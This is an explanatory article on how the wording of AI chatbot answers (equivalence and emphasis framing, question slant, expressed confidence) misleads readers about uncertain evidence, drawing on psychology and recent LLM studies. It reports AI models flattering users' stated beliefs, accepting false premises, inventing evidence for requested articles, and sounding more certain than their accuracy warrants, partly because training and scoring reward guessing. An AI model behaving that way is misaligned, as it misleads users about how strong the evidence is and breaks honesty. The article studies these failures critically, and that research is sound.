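# How the Framing of AI Answers Misleads Readers about Uncertain Information

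## What framing is and when an answer misleads

Framing is the choice of how to present information: which words to use, which facts to include, what to put first and how certain to sound. A framing effect occurs when that choice changes a person's judgment or decision. Scholars of social movements, bargaining, juries and voting all use the term. Druckman (2001) observed that so many scholars use it that it usually lacks a precise definition.

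Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a new setting for framing. Instead of the list of sources that a traditional search engine returns for readers to compare, an LLM returns one answer in finished prose, with the emphasis and tone already set. Even if every sentence of that answer is true, it can still mislead readers about how strong, general or settled the evidence is.

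Three features of wording matter most. Equivalence framing describes the same fact in logically equivalent ways, as when a surgeon tells a patient either that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die. Emphasis framing selects, orders or stresses some true considerations over others. *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) includes the example of a politician who can present aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a public expense. Expressed confidence is how certain the wording makes an answer sound. For example, "this drug prevents migraine" sounds more certain than "this drug may prevent migraine".

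Equivalence and emphasis framing differ in what counts as a mistake. Two equivalent descriptions report the same outcomes, so classical decision theory requires the same choice under both. Emphasis frames raise different considerations, so a voter who favors a policy more when it is described as a humanitarian act than as an expense may be reasoning perfectly well. Kühberger cites a count of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007, in which about 60% studied emphasis and only about 20% studied equivalence, the type tested in the field's best-known experiment.

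### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read a description of the programmes in terms of lives saved, and the other read about the same programmes in terms of deaths.

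| Description | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose this | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is: 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people will die: 22% chose this | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do: 78% |

The two rows describe the same programmes. If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, and each gamble also yields 200 survivors on average (1/3 × 600). Choosing between the sure option and the gamble is a matter of taste, but switching from one to the other because the wording changed is harder to defend.

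Tversky and Kahneman explained the switch with prospect theory, which holds that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each further life saved adds a little less value than the one before, so saving 200 for certain feels better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Each further death also adds a little less pain, so 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-in-three chance of 600.

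Kühberger favours a different interpretation. "200 people will be saved" leaves the other 400 unmentioned, while the gamble states both outcomes. In an experiment where the sure option read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", the framing effect disappeared. It is unclear whether adding the second label or the second number removed the effect. But if omitting the 400 causes much of the effect, then even this textbook case of equivalence framing depends partly on omission, as emphasis framing does.

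The effect has replicated well, but at a smaller size. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment with 36 samples totalling 6,344 people and found the effect again. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, puts its size in that study at 53% to 67% of the original. Gaines also tried to replicate the effect with 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020, using a scenario about COVID rules, but failed. The share choosing the sure option differed by about 5 percentage points between the two descriptions, compared with 50 points in 1981. Gaines's version used the wording "save 200 of those 600 people", which made the arithmetic easier to see. Most of 11 other estimates from 2020 found the effect, though none matched the original.

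None of this shows how much a chatbot's wording will influence readers. An LLM's answer about evidence often describes one quantity, as when ground beef is labelled 80% lean or 20% fat, and seldom offers a choice between a sure thing and a gamble. Kühberger judges the evidence on single-quantity descriptions mostly positive but thin. In one meta-analysis on food, favourable wording strongly affected attitudes but had almost no effect on what people intended to do.

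### One trial, three answers

In an invented trial, researchers followed 1,000 adults aged 40 to 60 for one year, giving 500 a drug and 500 a placebo. Twenty people on placebo and 10 on the drug got the illness. The risk ratio, which is the risk on the drug divided by the risk on placebo, is 0.50. Its approximate 95% interval, roughly the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.24 to 1.06. A ratio of 1 would mean that the drug made no difference, so the data fit anything from a cut in risk of about three quarters to a slight increase.

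A user asks an LLM whether the drug prevents the illness. Here are three possible answers, all accurate:

- "In a placebo-controlled trial of 1,000 adults, people who took the drug fell ill half as often."
- "In a one-year trial, 98% of people on the drug avoided the illness, compared with 96% of people on placebo."
- "A trial of 1,000 adults found no statistically significant difference between the drug and placebo."

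"Half as often" makes the drug sound powerful. It gives a relative risk without the absolute one, so a reader cannot tell a fall from 40 in 100 to 20 in 100 from a fall from 4 in 100 to 2 in 100. The answer with 98% and 96% does contain the absolute risks, but by counting the people who stayed well it makes the benefit look tiny, and it gives no hint that chance might account for the gap. "No statistically significant difference" invites the conclusion that the drug does nothing, although the best single estimate is that it halves the risk. (Had the model written "the drug halves the risk", a generic with no trial, age group or time limit attached, it would have claimed more than the trial showed.)

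An answer misleads when it leaves the reader with a belief that the evidence doesn't support, even if every sentence is true and nobody intended to mislead. In the invented trial, the evidence suggests that about 4 in 100 adults aged 40 to 60 fall ill in a year without the drug and perhaps 2 in 100 with it, with real doubt about whether the drug works at all. A reader can overestimate or underestimate either the drug's effect or the doubt about it. Whether an answer misleads also depends on the reader, since "no statistically significant difference" will mislead few statisticians.

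LLMs can produce this kind of distortion while keeping nearly all the facts. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested models on 160 scenarios, each with six stipulated facts about something like a fund or an insurance plan, three favourable and three adverse. Each model summarised the facts once under a neutral instruction and once in a role with a goal, such as an enrolment specialist whose programme wanted more families to sign up. Across 12 model configurations, the summaries included about 99% of the facts under both instructions, so checking only for missing facts would not have revealed the distortion. When given a goal, all 12 put favourable facts earlier and used wording that favoured the goal more, although the change in order was not statistically significant in one. For example, an $8,900 cap on a family's yearly costs became "just $8,900".

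The team also had two annotators compare 50 pairs of summaries and pick any that created a "more favorable impression than the complete evidence warrants". They picked the goal-driven summary in 56% of judgments on the most distorted pairs and 14% on the least distorted. When asked separately which summary would make a reader more likely to act as the institution wanted, they picked the goal-driven one in 80% and 50% of judgments, respectively. The annotators evidently could find a text persuasive without finding it misleading, as they should. But there were only two annotators, and they could see all six facts. A family choosing insurance would see only the summary, and the study did not measure what such a family would believe. The first question also covered only overly favorable impressions, so the study would not detect when a reader wrongly dismissed the invented drug.

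### Three kinds of uncertainty

A reader also needs to know why a matter is uncertain, because "It is unclear" can describe three situations that each call for a different response.

**The model lacks the information.** *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses* (Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks about a 2024 car when the model's training ended in 2023. The user, or a model with a search tool, can look up the answer.

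**The evidence is weak.** If the invented trial is the only one, readers can't find out by searching whether the drug works, because thirty cases of illness are too few to tell. Only more research can narrow the range of plausible effects.

**Informed people disagree because of values or definitions.** Two doctors can accept every number in a trial and still disagree about whether preventing an illness in 2 people out of 100 justifies giving all 100 a daily pill. They can also disagree about whether a very mild case should count as the illness, and a larger trial would not settle either question.

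Careless wording makes one of these look like another. If a model lacks information about the relevant studies and answers that "there is little evidence", it makes a false statement about the research. If it calls the doctors' dispute "scientifically uncertain", the reader may wait for data that cannot settle the dispute.

Prabhudesai and colleagues classify uncertainty differently. Besides missing knowledge, they include prompt ambiguity, such as a question about fuel economy that doesn't specify city or highway driving, and outcome variability. For example, a drive across Manhattan may take 20 minutes or 45, however much information the model has about the route. Similarly, even if the drug certainly halved the risk, nobody could tell a particular patient whether they would fall ill. They don't include disagreement over values in their classification.

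They also asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, questions about vehicles and deliveries to test whether a model's output shows which kind of uncertainty is present. The spread of probability over the model's five most likely answers distinguished the kinds better than the probability of its single answer, which could not separate them. Ambiguous questions often produced two peaks, a question about a fictional car produced a low, flat spread, and delivery times produced roughly a bell curve. The test was small, but it suggests that a single confidence figure omits information that the reader could use.

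Confidence figures are still useful, and the usual way to test them is to check their calibration, which is how well stated or felt confidence matches how often the answers are right. For example, about 80% of the answers that someone holds with 80% confidence should be correct. One can check the calibration of an answer's wording, a reader's feeling of certainty, or model confidence. Model confidence is the probability that an answer is right, as researchers estimate it from the model itself, for example from its token probabilities (the probabilities it assigns to each possible next piece of text) or from repeated samples. These kinds of confidence can differ. For example, a model's samples may vary widely while its prose sounds sure.

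Calibration can only be measured over many answers, since one wrong answer at 80% confidence doesn't show whether that confidence was too high. It also can't be applied to the doctors' dispute about the daily pill, because there is no correct verdict to score answers against.

### Whether any wording is neutral

There are good reasons to doubt that an unframed statement of the facts is available for comparison. A speaker has to choose whether to report how many people fell ill or how many stayed well, and listeners draw inferences from the choice. Kühberger describes research on this "information leakage": people tend to call a cup half full when they had expected it to be emptier, so the phrase suggests what the speaker expected. It is sensible to take such a cue from an informed human speaker, but it is far from obvious that an LLM's choice of words carries a comparable one.

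Instructions to be neutral do not remove the problem. In one insurance example from Giannouris and colleagues, the summary written to sell the plan opened with a promise of "predictable" coverage, while the summary written under the neutral instruction closed with a warning that costs were "unpredictable". Neither word was in the six facts. Giving both sides of a number also does not guarantee that people's choices will fall between those produced by each side alone. When Gaines gave some respondents both the lives saved and the deaths, they chose the sure option more often than people who had read either description alone.

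The objection is right about neutrality, but some wordings may still produce more accurate beliefs than others, and researchers can test this. They could give each of the three answers about the invented trial to a different group, then ask how many people in 100 would fall ill in a year without the drug, how many would with it, and how sure the reader is that the drug works. They could then compare the replies with 4, 2 and "far from sure". Readers of "half as often" can only guess at the 4 and the 2, because that answer contains neither. Readers of the 98% and 96% answer can work out both by subtraction, though whether they will has to be tested.

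The reply has limits. When people disagree about values, there is no accurate verdict, and an answer can at most accurately describe what they disagree about. Also, someone who fully understands what each option in the disease problem means for all 600 people might still prefer the sure option under one description and the gamble under the other. That person's beliefs are accurate, so by this standard nobody has misled them, even though the wording determined their choice.

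## How the user's question shapes the answer

The user in the invented trial asked a neutral question about whether the drug prevents the illness. Many real users ask slanted questions, such as "Is this drug dangerous?" or "Why does this drug work so well?" The slant can affect the evidence, premises and conclusion in the model's answer.

If a chatbot searches the web, it builds its search terms from the question, and a search for a drug's dangers mostly returns pages about side effects. Wording matters even without a search. An LLM writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from everything before it, so the word "dangerous" in a question makes sentences about harm more likely. The question "Why does this drug work so well?" presupposes, or takes for granted, that the drug works well. The model can challenge that claim, or it can go straight to explaining a benefit that one small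 trial did not establish. A yes-or-no question calls for a verdict, and after a list of four side effects, the model's most likely next words may be "yes, it can be."

### Opposite questions about the same trials

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the search step to test the effect of wording alone. For each of 368 systematic reviews of medical research published by the organisation Cochrane, they gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the abstracts of the underlying clinical trials, about five on average. They used templates to write 6,614 pairs of oppositely framed questions, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" The models answered in about 150 words with citations. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each answer implied that the treatment made a medical outcome higher, lower or no different,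 or left the matter uncertain. Two answers counted as agreeing if they got the same verdict.

A model can give different answers to the same question, so the team also asked each model every positive question twice. The repeated questions produced conflicting answers 23.8% of the time, compared with 28.0% for oppositely framed questions. Most of the disagreement was therefore ordinary variation between samples, and framing added about four percentage points.

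| Questions | Same question twice | Opposite framings | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions in technical language | 76.2% | 72.0% | 4.2 |
| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 |
| Four-turn conversations | 78.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 |
| Plain-language comparison: technical terms | 76.1% | 71.5% | 4.6 |
| Plain-language comparison: plain terms | 75.5% | 71.9% | 3.6 |

Opposite framing lowered agreement for every type of question, including those about safety, cost and a relative's experience. The drop was largest for the pair "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?" The team suggests that this type of question relies more on the model to weigh the evidence.

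In the conversations, the simulated patient asked about effectiveness, mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, asked for confirmation ("that's safe right?" or "that's dangerous right?") and finally thanked the model for advice it might not have given. The gap generally grew with each turn, except with GPT-5.1 and one small medical model. The team had expected plain language to make the models easier to sway, but found no significant difference between asking about "womb cancer" and asking about "uterine carcinosarcoma". They point out that every model received the same abstracts, whereas in ordinary use a plain question might retrieve different documents from a technical one.

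The four-point gap is a rough estimate. The judging model scored only 67% on a harder test of the same kind, and the team did not systematically check its verdicts against human ones. Random errors by the judge would add disagreement to both kinds of pair, which would tend to hide part of a real difference. But the team repeated only the positive questions, so if negative questions like "How ineffective is X?" produce less stable answers in general, some of the gap reflects that instability. Agreement rates also don't show whether the negative question drew the more negative answer, and two answers could disagree merely because one implied "no different" and the other "uncertain".

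The ordinary variation between answers may matter more to a patient than how the question is framed. For nearly a quarter of the repeated questions, the AI drew a different conclusion from the same trials, and a patient who asks only once can't know that.

### Sycophancy

Patients in these questions mostly hinted at what they believed. Users often state their view outright, which makes it easier to measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe or want. (Training on human preferences is one cause.)

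In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had about 1,500 Americans make decisions such as how much money to share with a stranger or how to invest. Participants first reported which way they were leaning, and the default opening message to the chatbot mentioned that leaning. On average, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the leaning than one that opposed it. This is emphasis framing, because people who lean in opposite directions get different selections of arguments, even though each argument may be sound. The researchers also sent the opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. They found a similar average level of sycophancy and no upward trend over time.

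Small changes in how a user expresses a preference can have a large effect on how often AI models agree. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) gave 106 models 20 personal choices, such as whether to call a cat Luna or Willow, and asked for a yes or no. It asked about both options in each choice, so a model's own preference between them cancelled out. The models said yes to 48% of neutral questions ("Is Luna the better choice?"), 41% of those ending in "right?" and 68% of those ending in "maybe?" When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by an average of 24 percentage points, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

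Within most model families, older models agreed more when the user added "right?" and newer ones agreed less. The newer models still agreed with the same preference when the user stated it without "right?", so the improvement may be limited to that phrasing. The size of the effect also depends on which question is treated as neutral. Compared with "Should I go with Luna?", which drew a yes 71% of the time, adding "right?" lowered agreement by 17 points instead of 7.

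Firm statements seem to get more agreement on other kinds of question. *Ask don't tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) compared yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine with statements of the same content. The statements ranged from plain assertions to beliefs and convictions, according to AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute. Parikh reports that the study found sycophancy rising from question to statement to conviction. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) presented 18 small open models with falsehoods, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 styles. Commands ("Remember that...") and appeals to authority were among the most persuasive, while "might be" and reports of what somebody's brother believes were among the least. Parikh's choices, unlike questions about capitals, had no correct answer,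 so a model could accept both that Luna might be better and that Willow might be. This may explain why tentative users got more agreement there.

Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, compared stating a belief with asking for support. They wrote 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle, and sent each one ten times to six models. Every prompt stated a belief and asked for a yes or no with a short explanation. Half also contained an instruction to focus on reasons and evidence either for or against the user's view. The prompts came in mirror-image versions, so a model that ignored these cues would match them 50% of the time.

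When a prompt gave an explicit instruction, the models' verdicts followed it 63% to 84% of the time, depending on the topic. When it only stated a belief, the verdicts matched that belief 43% to 57% of the time. This match rate was significantly above 50% for four topics: climate change, freedom of speech, LGBT rights and World War II. However, the evidence for climate change was borderline, and ten replies to the same prompt are not independent tests. In this experiment, asking for one-sided evidence had a large effect on the verdicts, and mentioning a belief had a small effect at most.

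A user who requests supporting evidence should get some, but the instruction to provide it also changed the models' verdicts. Even in mathematics, the verdicts followed the instruction 75% of the time. When asked whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, some models brought up spherical or hyperbolic geometry, where the sum is different, which can justify a "no". That answer would mislead almost anyone who asked, even though the geometry is correct. On opinion topics, the explanations often argued for the chosen verdict and ignored opposing arguments.

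A user's belief can shape the answer even when it doesn't appear in the current conversation, because some chatbots keep notes about a user from earlier chats. *PersistBench* (2026) tested models with beliefs stored in this way and recorded sycophantic answers in 89% of health cases and 99% of financial ones, averaged across models. Turning the memory off reduced these rates substantially.

### False premises

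Users can also build a belief into a question without stating it. A model that directly answers "Why does this drug prevent the illness?" confirms that the drug works. About a quarter of the questions in CREPE, a collection of real questions from a Reddit forum, rest on a false presupposition. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that models answered these as fluently as the sound ones, so a reader would get no warning from the style. In a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues, as reported by Yun and colleagues, leading models corrected false presuppositions in questions about cancer less than half the time.

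*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether models do better if they write out their reasoning before answering. The study turned each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into requests at five levels, according to how strongly they assumed the claim was true. The mildest was a neutral question, stronger ones took supporting evidence for granted, and the strongest demanded an article that backed the claim with citations. Reasoning raised accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims overall, and 37% to 70% at the strongest level.

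The team then read 240 responses in which two of the models supported a false claim. In 43% of them, the written reasoning showed the model selecting supportive information, leaving out contrary evidence or misrepresenting facts. About 12% involved invented evidence, almost always when the user asked for an article.

The models did worst on claims with mixed evidence. The team counted a response to these claims as accurate only if it took neither side, and the reasoning models did so 4% to 18% of the time. In four of the six models, reasoning made neutral responses rarer. The scores are low partly because some requests explicitly asked for a supportive article, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which were available in December 2025. Still, a model that reasons its way to a firm conclusion on mixed evidence misleads readers about how settled the matter is.

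### Narrow questions and what people believe afterwards

The harm slanted answers do depends on how often people ask slanted questions and whether they believe what they read. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of both questions, with 9,906 people. In the "narrow search effect," people's beliefs influence their search terms, and search tools designed for relevance return results that match those terms. As a result, people's beliefs change less than they would after a broader search.

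Participants with a more favourable view of caffeine, nuclear energy or bitcoin tended to write more favourable search terms, but the correlations were modest, ranging from 0.13 to 0.24 across six topics. Most search terms did not lean either way. When people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34, yet only 8% reported searching to confirm what they already believed. People can therefore ask slanted questions while sincerely trying to learn.

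Researchers randomly assigned 774 people to read ChatGPT's reply to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". The two groups' beliefs then differed in the direction of their queries, by about half a standard deviation for nuclear energy, gas prices and crime rates, even though the replies acknowledged the opposing view. The study used GPT-3.5, which is much older than current models, and the assigned queries were blunter than most people's own. Slanted searches also affected behaviour. Among Dutch students who looked up either the benefits or the risks of caffeine on Google, 52% of the benefits group chose a caffeinated drink to take home, compared with 36% of the risks group.

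Broader answers changed users' beliefs in an experiment where 793 people wrote their own questions about how age affects mental abilities. Half used a chatbot instructed to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the others used one instructed to give a balanced view with several perspectives. Both chatbots had a limit of 250 words. People who got the broader answers ended with a more positive view of how mental abilities change with age (an average rating of 3.98, against 3.40). The two groups rated the answers about equally useful and relevant. The researchers did not check the beliefs against the evidence, so the experiment does not show whether broader answers made people's beliefs more accurate.

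Leaving the correction to users worked less well. A second search did not weaken the link between earlier and later beliefs. Asking people beforehand to imagine the results of the opposite search reduced but did not remove the effect of the assigned search terms.

Searching the web can weaken a false belief even when the searcher is trying to confirm it. In *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, web searches reduced belief in misinformation on average, whatever goal the researchers gave the searchers. The largest reduction came among people inclined to believe the misinformation who were told to look for confirmation. Perhaps the web mostly contradicted the misinformation, so even people looking for support found the correction. A chatbot that returns only what matches the question would remove that chance. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) describes a related problem in a catalogue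 of live events, where people using AI chat saw a narrower range of the available events and more often asked for events that weren't in the catalogue.

### Whether following the user's frame is just being responsive

Someone who asks "Is this drug dangerous?" wants to know about harms, and an answer that is half about benefits would be evasive. For this reason, some of the question pairs that Yun and colleagues used are not equivalent. Some studies can show that a treatment is good for a condition while others show that it is harmful, so accurate answers to a question about benefits and one about harms should differ.

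Conlon and Schwardmann provide good evidence that a slanted answer can still help. In their experiment, people who had leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices after talking to a sycophantic chatbot than people who had decided without one. The gap between the two sides shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 researchers they surveyed had predicted it would grow. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that the chatbot still supplied useful facts and counterarguments, and that users, on average, discounted its flattery. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more supportive, the benefit shrank, but the two sides did not end up significantly further apart than people who had no chatbot.

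These results should reduce the worry about sycophancy in everyday decisions. They are less informative about uncertain evidence, because the conversations lasted four minutes at most and the tasks were mainly economic choices. Participants also became more confident that they had chosen well, including on subjective tasks, where nobody could check whether the extra confidence was justified.

Challenging more premises also has a drawback. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that premise-checking methods can make answers to ordinary questions worse, because a weak fact-checker rejects true premises it cannot prove. When most premises are true, wrong corrections can be nearly as common as right ones. Suppose 250 of 1,000 questions rest on a false premise, and a checker catches 80% of these but also rejects 20% of the true premises. It would rightly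 correct 200 users and wrongly correct 150.

The objection therefore justifies letting the user's question set the answer's topic, but not its verdict. "Does the drug work?" and "Does the drug not work?" should get the same answer. In the invented trial, fewer people fell ill on the drug than on placebo, but too few fell ill overall to be sure that the drug works. A model asked whether the drug is dangerous may spend its whole answer on side effects, provided that it gives the same rates, with the same doubts, as it would if asked whether the drug is safe.

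## How training affects how certain answers sound

Whether an answer expresses the right doubts depends partly on how developers trained the model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust it using example answers, ratings of its answers, and tasks whose answers a program can check. Post-training makes the model useful as an assistant, but it can weaken the link between how sure an answer sounds and how likely it is to be right.

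*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, used hedges such as "it's possible" in 7.5% of its responses, and never declined to answer.

### Measuring the two kinds of confidence

Researchers estimate a model's confidence in two main ways. The first is to give it a multiple-choice question and read the probability it assigns to each letter just before it answers. If it gives B a probability of 0.55 and picks B, its confidence is 55%. This takes little compute, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide.

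The other way is to ask the same question repeatedly and compare the answers. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) does this sentence by sentence. If a model writes that the drug in the invented trial prevents the illness, and 8 of 20 new answers contradict that sentence, its confidence in the sentence is 60%. This works for ordinary prose, but it measures consistency, so a model that repeats a mistake every time gets 100%.

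Expressed confidence is easiest to measure when the model states a number. To measure confidence expressed in words, researchers ask people or another model how decisive a sentence sounds, and they count hedges and strengtheners (phrases like "I'm certain"). Ulmer and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on getting models to express uncertainty and found that most relied on prompting and used only numbers, so there is less research on the words that users read.

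To test calibration, researchers usually group answers by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the gaps to get the expected calibration error. An error of 0.10 means that confidence differs from accuracy by 10 percentage points on average. Ulmer and colleagues found errors of up to 44% in five commercial models, and the errors varied widely with the subject and the conversation.

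A model can have a low calibration error even if its stated confidence doesn't help readers tell which answers to trust. For example, a model that gets 60% of its answers right and states 60% confidence in every one has an error of zero. Researchers therefore also check discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

The choice of confidence measure can change which model's wording seems to match its confidence better. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared the wording of models that reason step by step with three estimates of their confidence. DeepSeek-R1-8B's wording matched its confidence better than the larger QwQ-32B's did on two of the estimates, but QwQ-32B was slightly ahead on the third, which used repeated sampling. Both models sounded highly decisive on difficult tasks.

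### Current measurements of the mismatch

In *When Confidence Fails* (August 2026), Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues tested whether models become less confident when they should. They gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and asked for an answer and a confidence score. They then repeated the questions with increasingly strong warnings that clinical details might be missing. In a separate experiment, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer."

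| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Stated confidence, original questions | Chose "insufficient information" | Stated confidence, correct option deleted | Wrong with confidence above 80%, correct option deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
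| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

(The fifth model, Llama-3-8B, was also heavily overconfident, but its published figures for the second experiment don't add up. They include more confident wrong answers than wrong answers.)

On the original questions, GPT-5's stated confidence was close to its accuracy, while the other three models were overconfident. After the deletion, GPT-5 chose "insufficient information" least often of the four, but its stated confidence fell the most, by about 12 points. A user who saw only its chosen answer would not see this drop.

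The warnings changed confidence very little, but they didn't remove any facts and accuracy hardly changed, so a well-calibrated model should have kept its confidence about the same. The paper interprets this result as a failure to recognise uncertainty, which is too harsh. The deletion experiment has a similar problem, because the patient's details were all still there. "None of these" would have been a more accurate replacement than "insufficient information", and some models might have chosen it more often. The study shows that models tend to pick a listed answer when all the listed answers are wrong, but it is weaker evidence of what they do when a doctor leaves out a symptom.

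Tahermazandarani and colleagues also compared each model's stated confidence with the probability it gave its chosen letter. After the deletion, Mistral's stated confidence averaged 99.8%, while its probabilities averaged 65.7%. GPT-4o's two figures were close, at 86.3% and 88.3%, but both were far too high. Matching an answer's wording to the model's own confidence therefore helps only if that confidence is reliable.

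Liu and Cohan tested hedges such as "perhaps" instead of numbers. They allowed for a model using a hedge differently from people but consistently, since a user could then learn what it means. Across 13 models and 11 sets of questions, they calculated each model's average confidence when it used a given hedge, then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence in other sentences containing the same hedge.

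For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 0.11 on the same kind of question and by 0.26 on a different kind. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they were off by only 0.08 and 0.12, but its averages barely differed from one hedge to another, so the small errors don't mean that its hedges were informative.

Most models ranked their phrases fairly consistently across question sets. Much of this consistency came from counting unhedged sentences as a category. Without that category, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader may therefore learn much more from whether these models hedge than from which hedge they use.

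One plausible reason is that models learn hedges from people. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people hedge to be polite, to defer to a manager or to avoid blame, and that some types of text contain more hedges than others. A model that imitates this writing will produce many hedges that have little to do with its chance of being wrong.

### Why scoring rewards guessing

Some errors begin in pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, use birthdays as an example. No pattern allows a model to work out a stranger's birthday, so it has to have learned the date. They prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. (The proof makes some simplifying assumptions, including that the model's probabilities are calibrated.)

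Pretrained models are often well calibrated, so pretraining doesn't explain why a model fails to admit that it is guessing. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart in which the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good outputs, but not afterwards.

Their explanation is that most tests of AI models work like an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions reliably and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it says "I don't know" to the other 40. Guessing raises its score to 70 on average but also produces an average of 30 false answers. Developers who choose models by their scores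 will prefer the model that guesses.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Let p be the chance that an answer is right and c the penalty for a wrong one. The expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c.

"I don't know" scores zero, so answering improves the expected score only if the probability of being right, p, is greater than c/(1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, answering is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of being right. A penalty of 1 makes it worthwhile above 50%, a penalty of 3 above 75% and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) In the example, a penalty of 1 would cut the guesser's score to 40, below the honest model's 60.

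Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide an admission of ignorance might still rank below a fair answer that contained a false claim. They argue that adding separate tests for false claims won't help much while the main tests keep rewarding guesses. They want the main tests to state a confidence threshold in the instructions, such as "answer only if you are more than 75% confident", and to penalize wrong answers accordingly.

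Telling existing models the penalty for a wrong answer isn't enough to change how they behave. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty, which ranged up to 100 points, and let them abstain. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. But the models almost never abstained, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test on which they were often wrong. Telling them to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

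The team then applied the threshold rule on the models' behalf, discarding any answer whose stated confidence was too low. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's adjusted score from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. Wang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models have useful information about their uncertainty and fail to act on it. The scores support only part of that conclusion, because much of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. All ten models still scored below zero, the score a model would get by answering "I don't know" to every question.

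These results fit the idea that training teaches models to always give an answer, but the experiment didn't vary the training, so it can't show whether training is the cause. The scoring argument also explains guessing better than it explains confident wording. If a grader checks only the final letter, "it's probably B" and "it's definitely B" earn the same mark, so something else must favour one wording over the other.

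### What raters prefer

Human ratings probably affect how certain a chatbot's answers sound. In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. The chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike hedges, the chatbot learns to leave them out.

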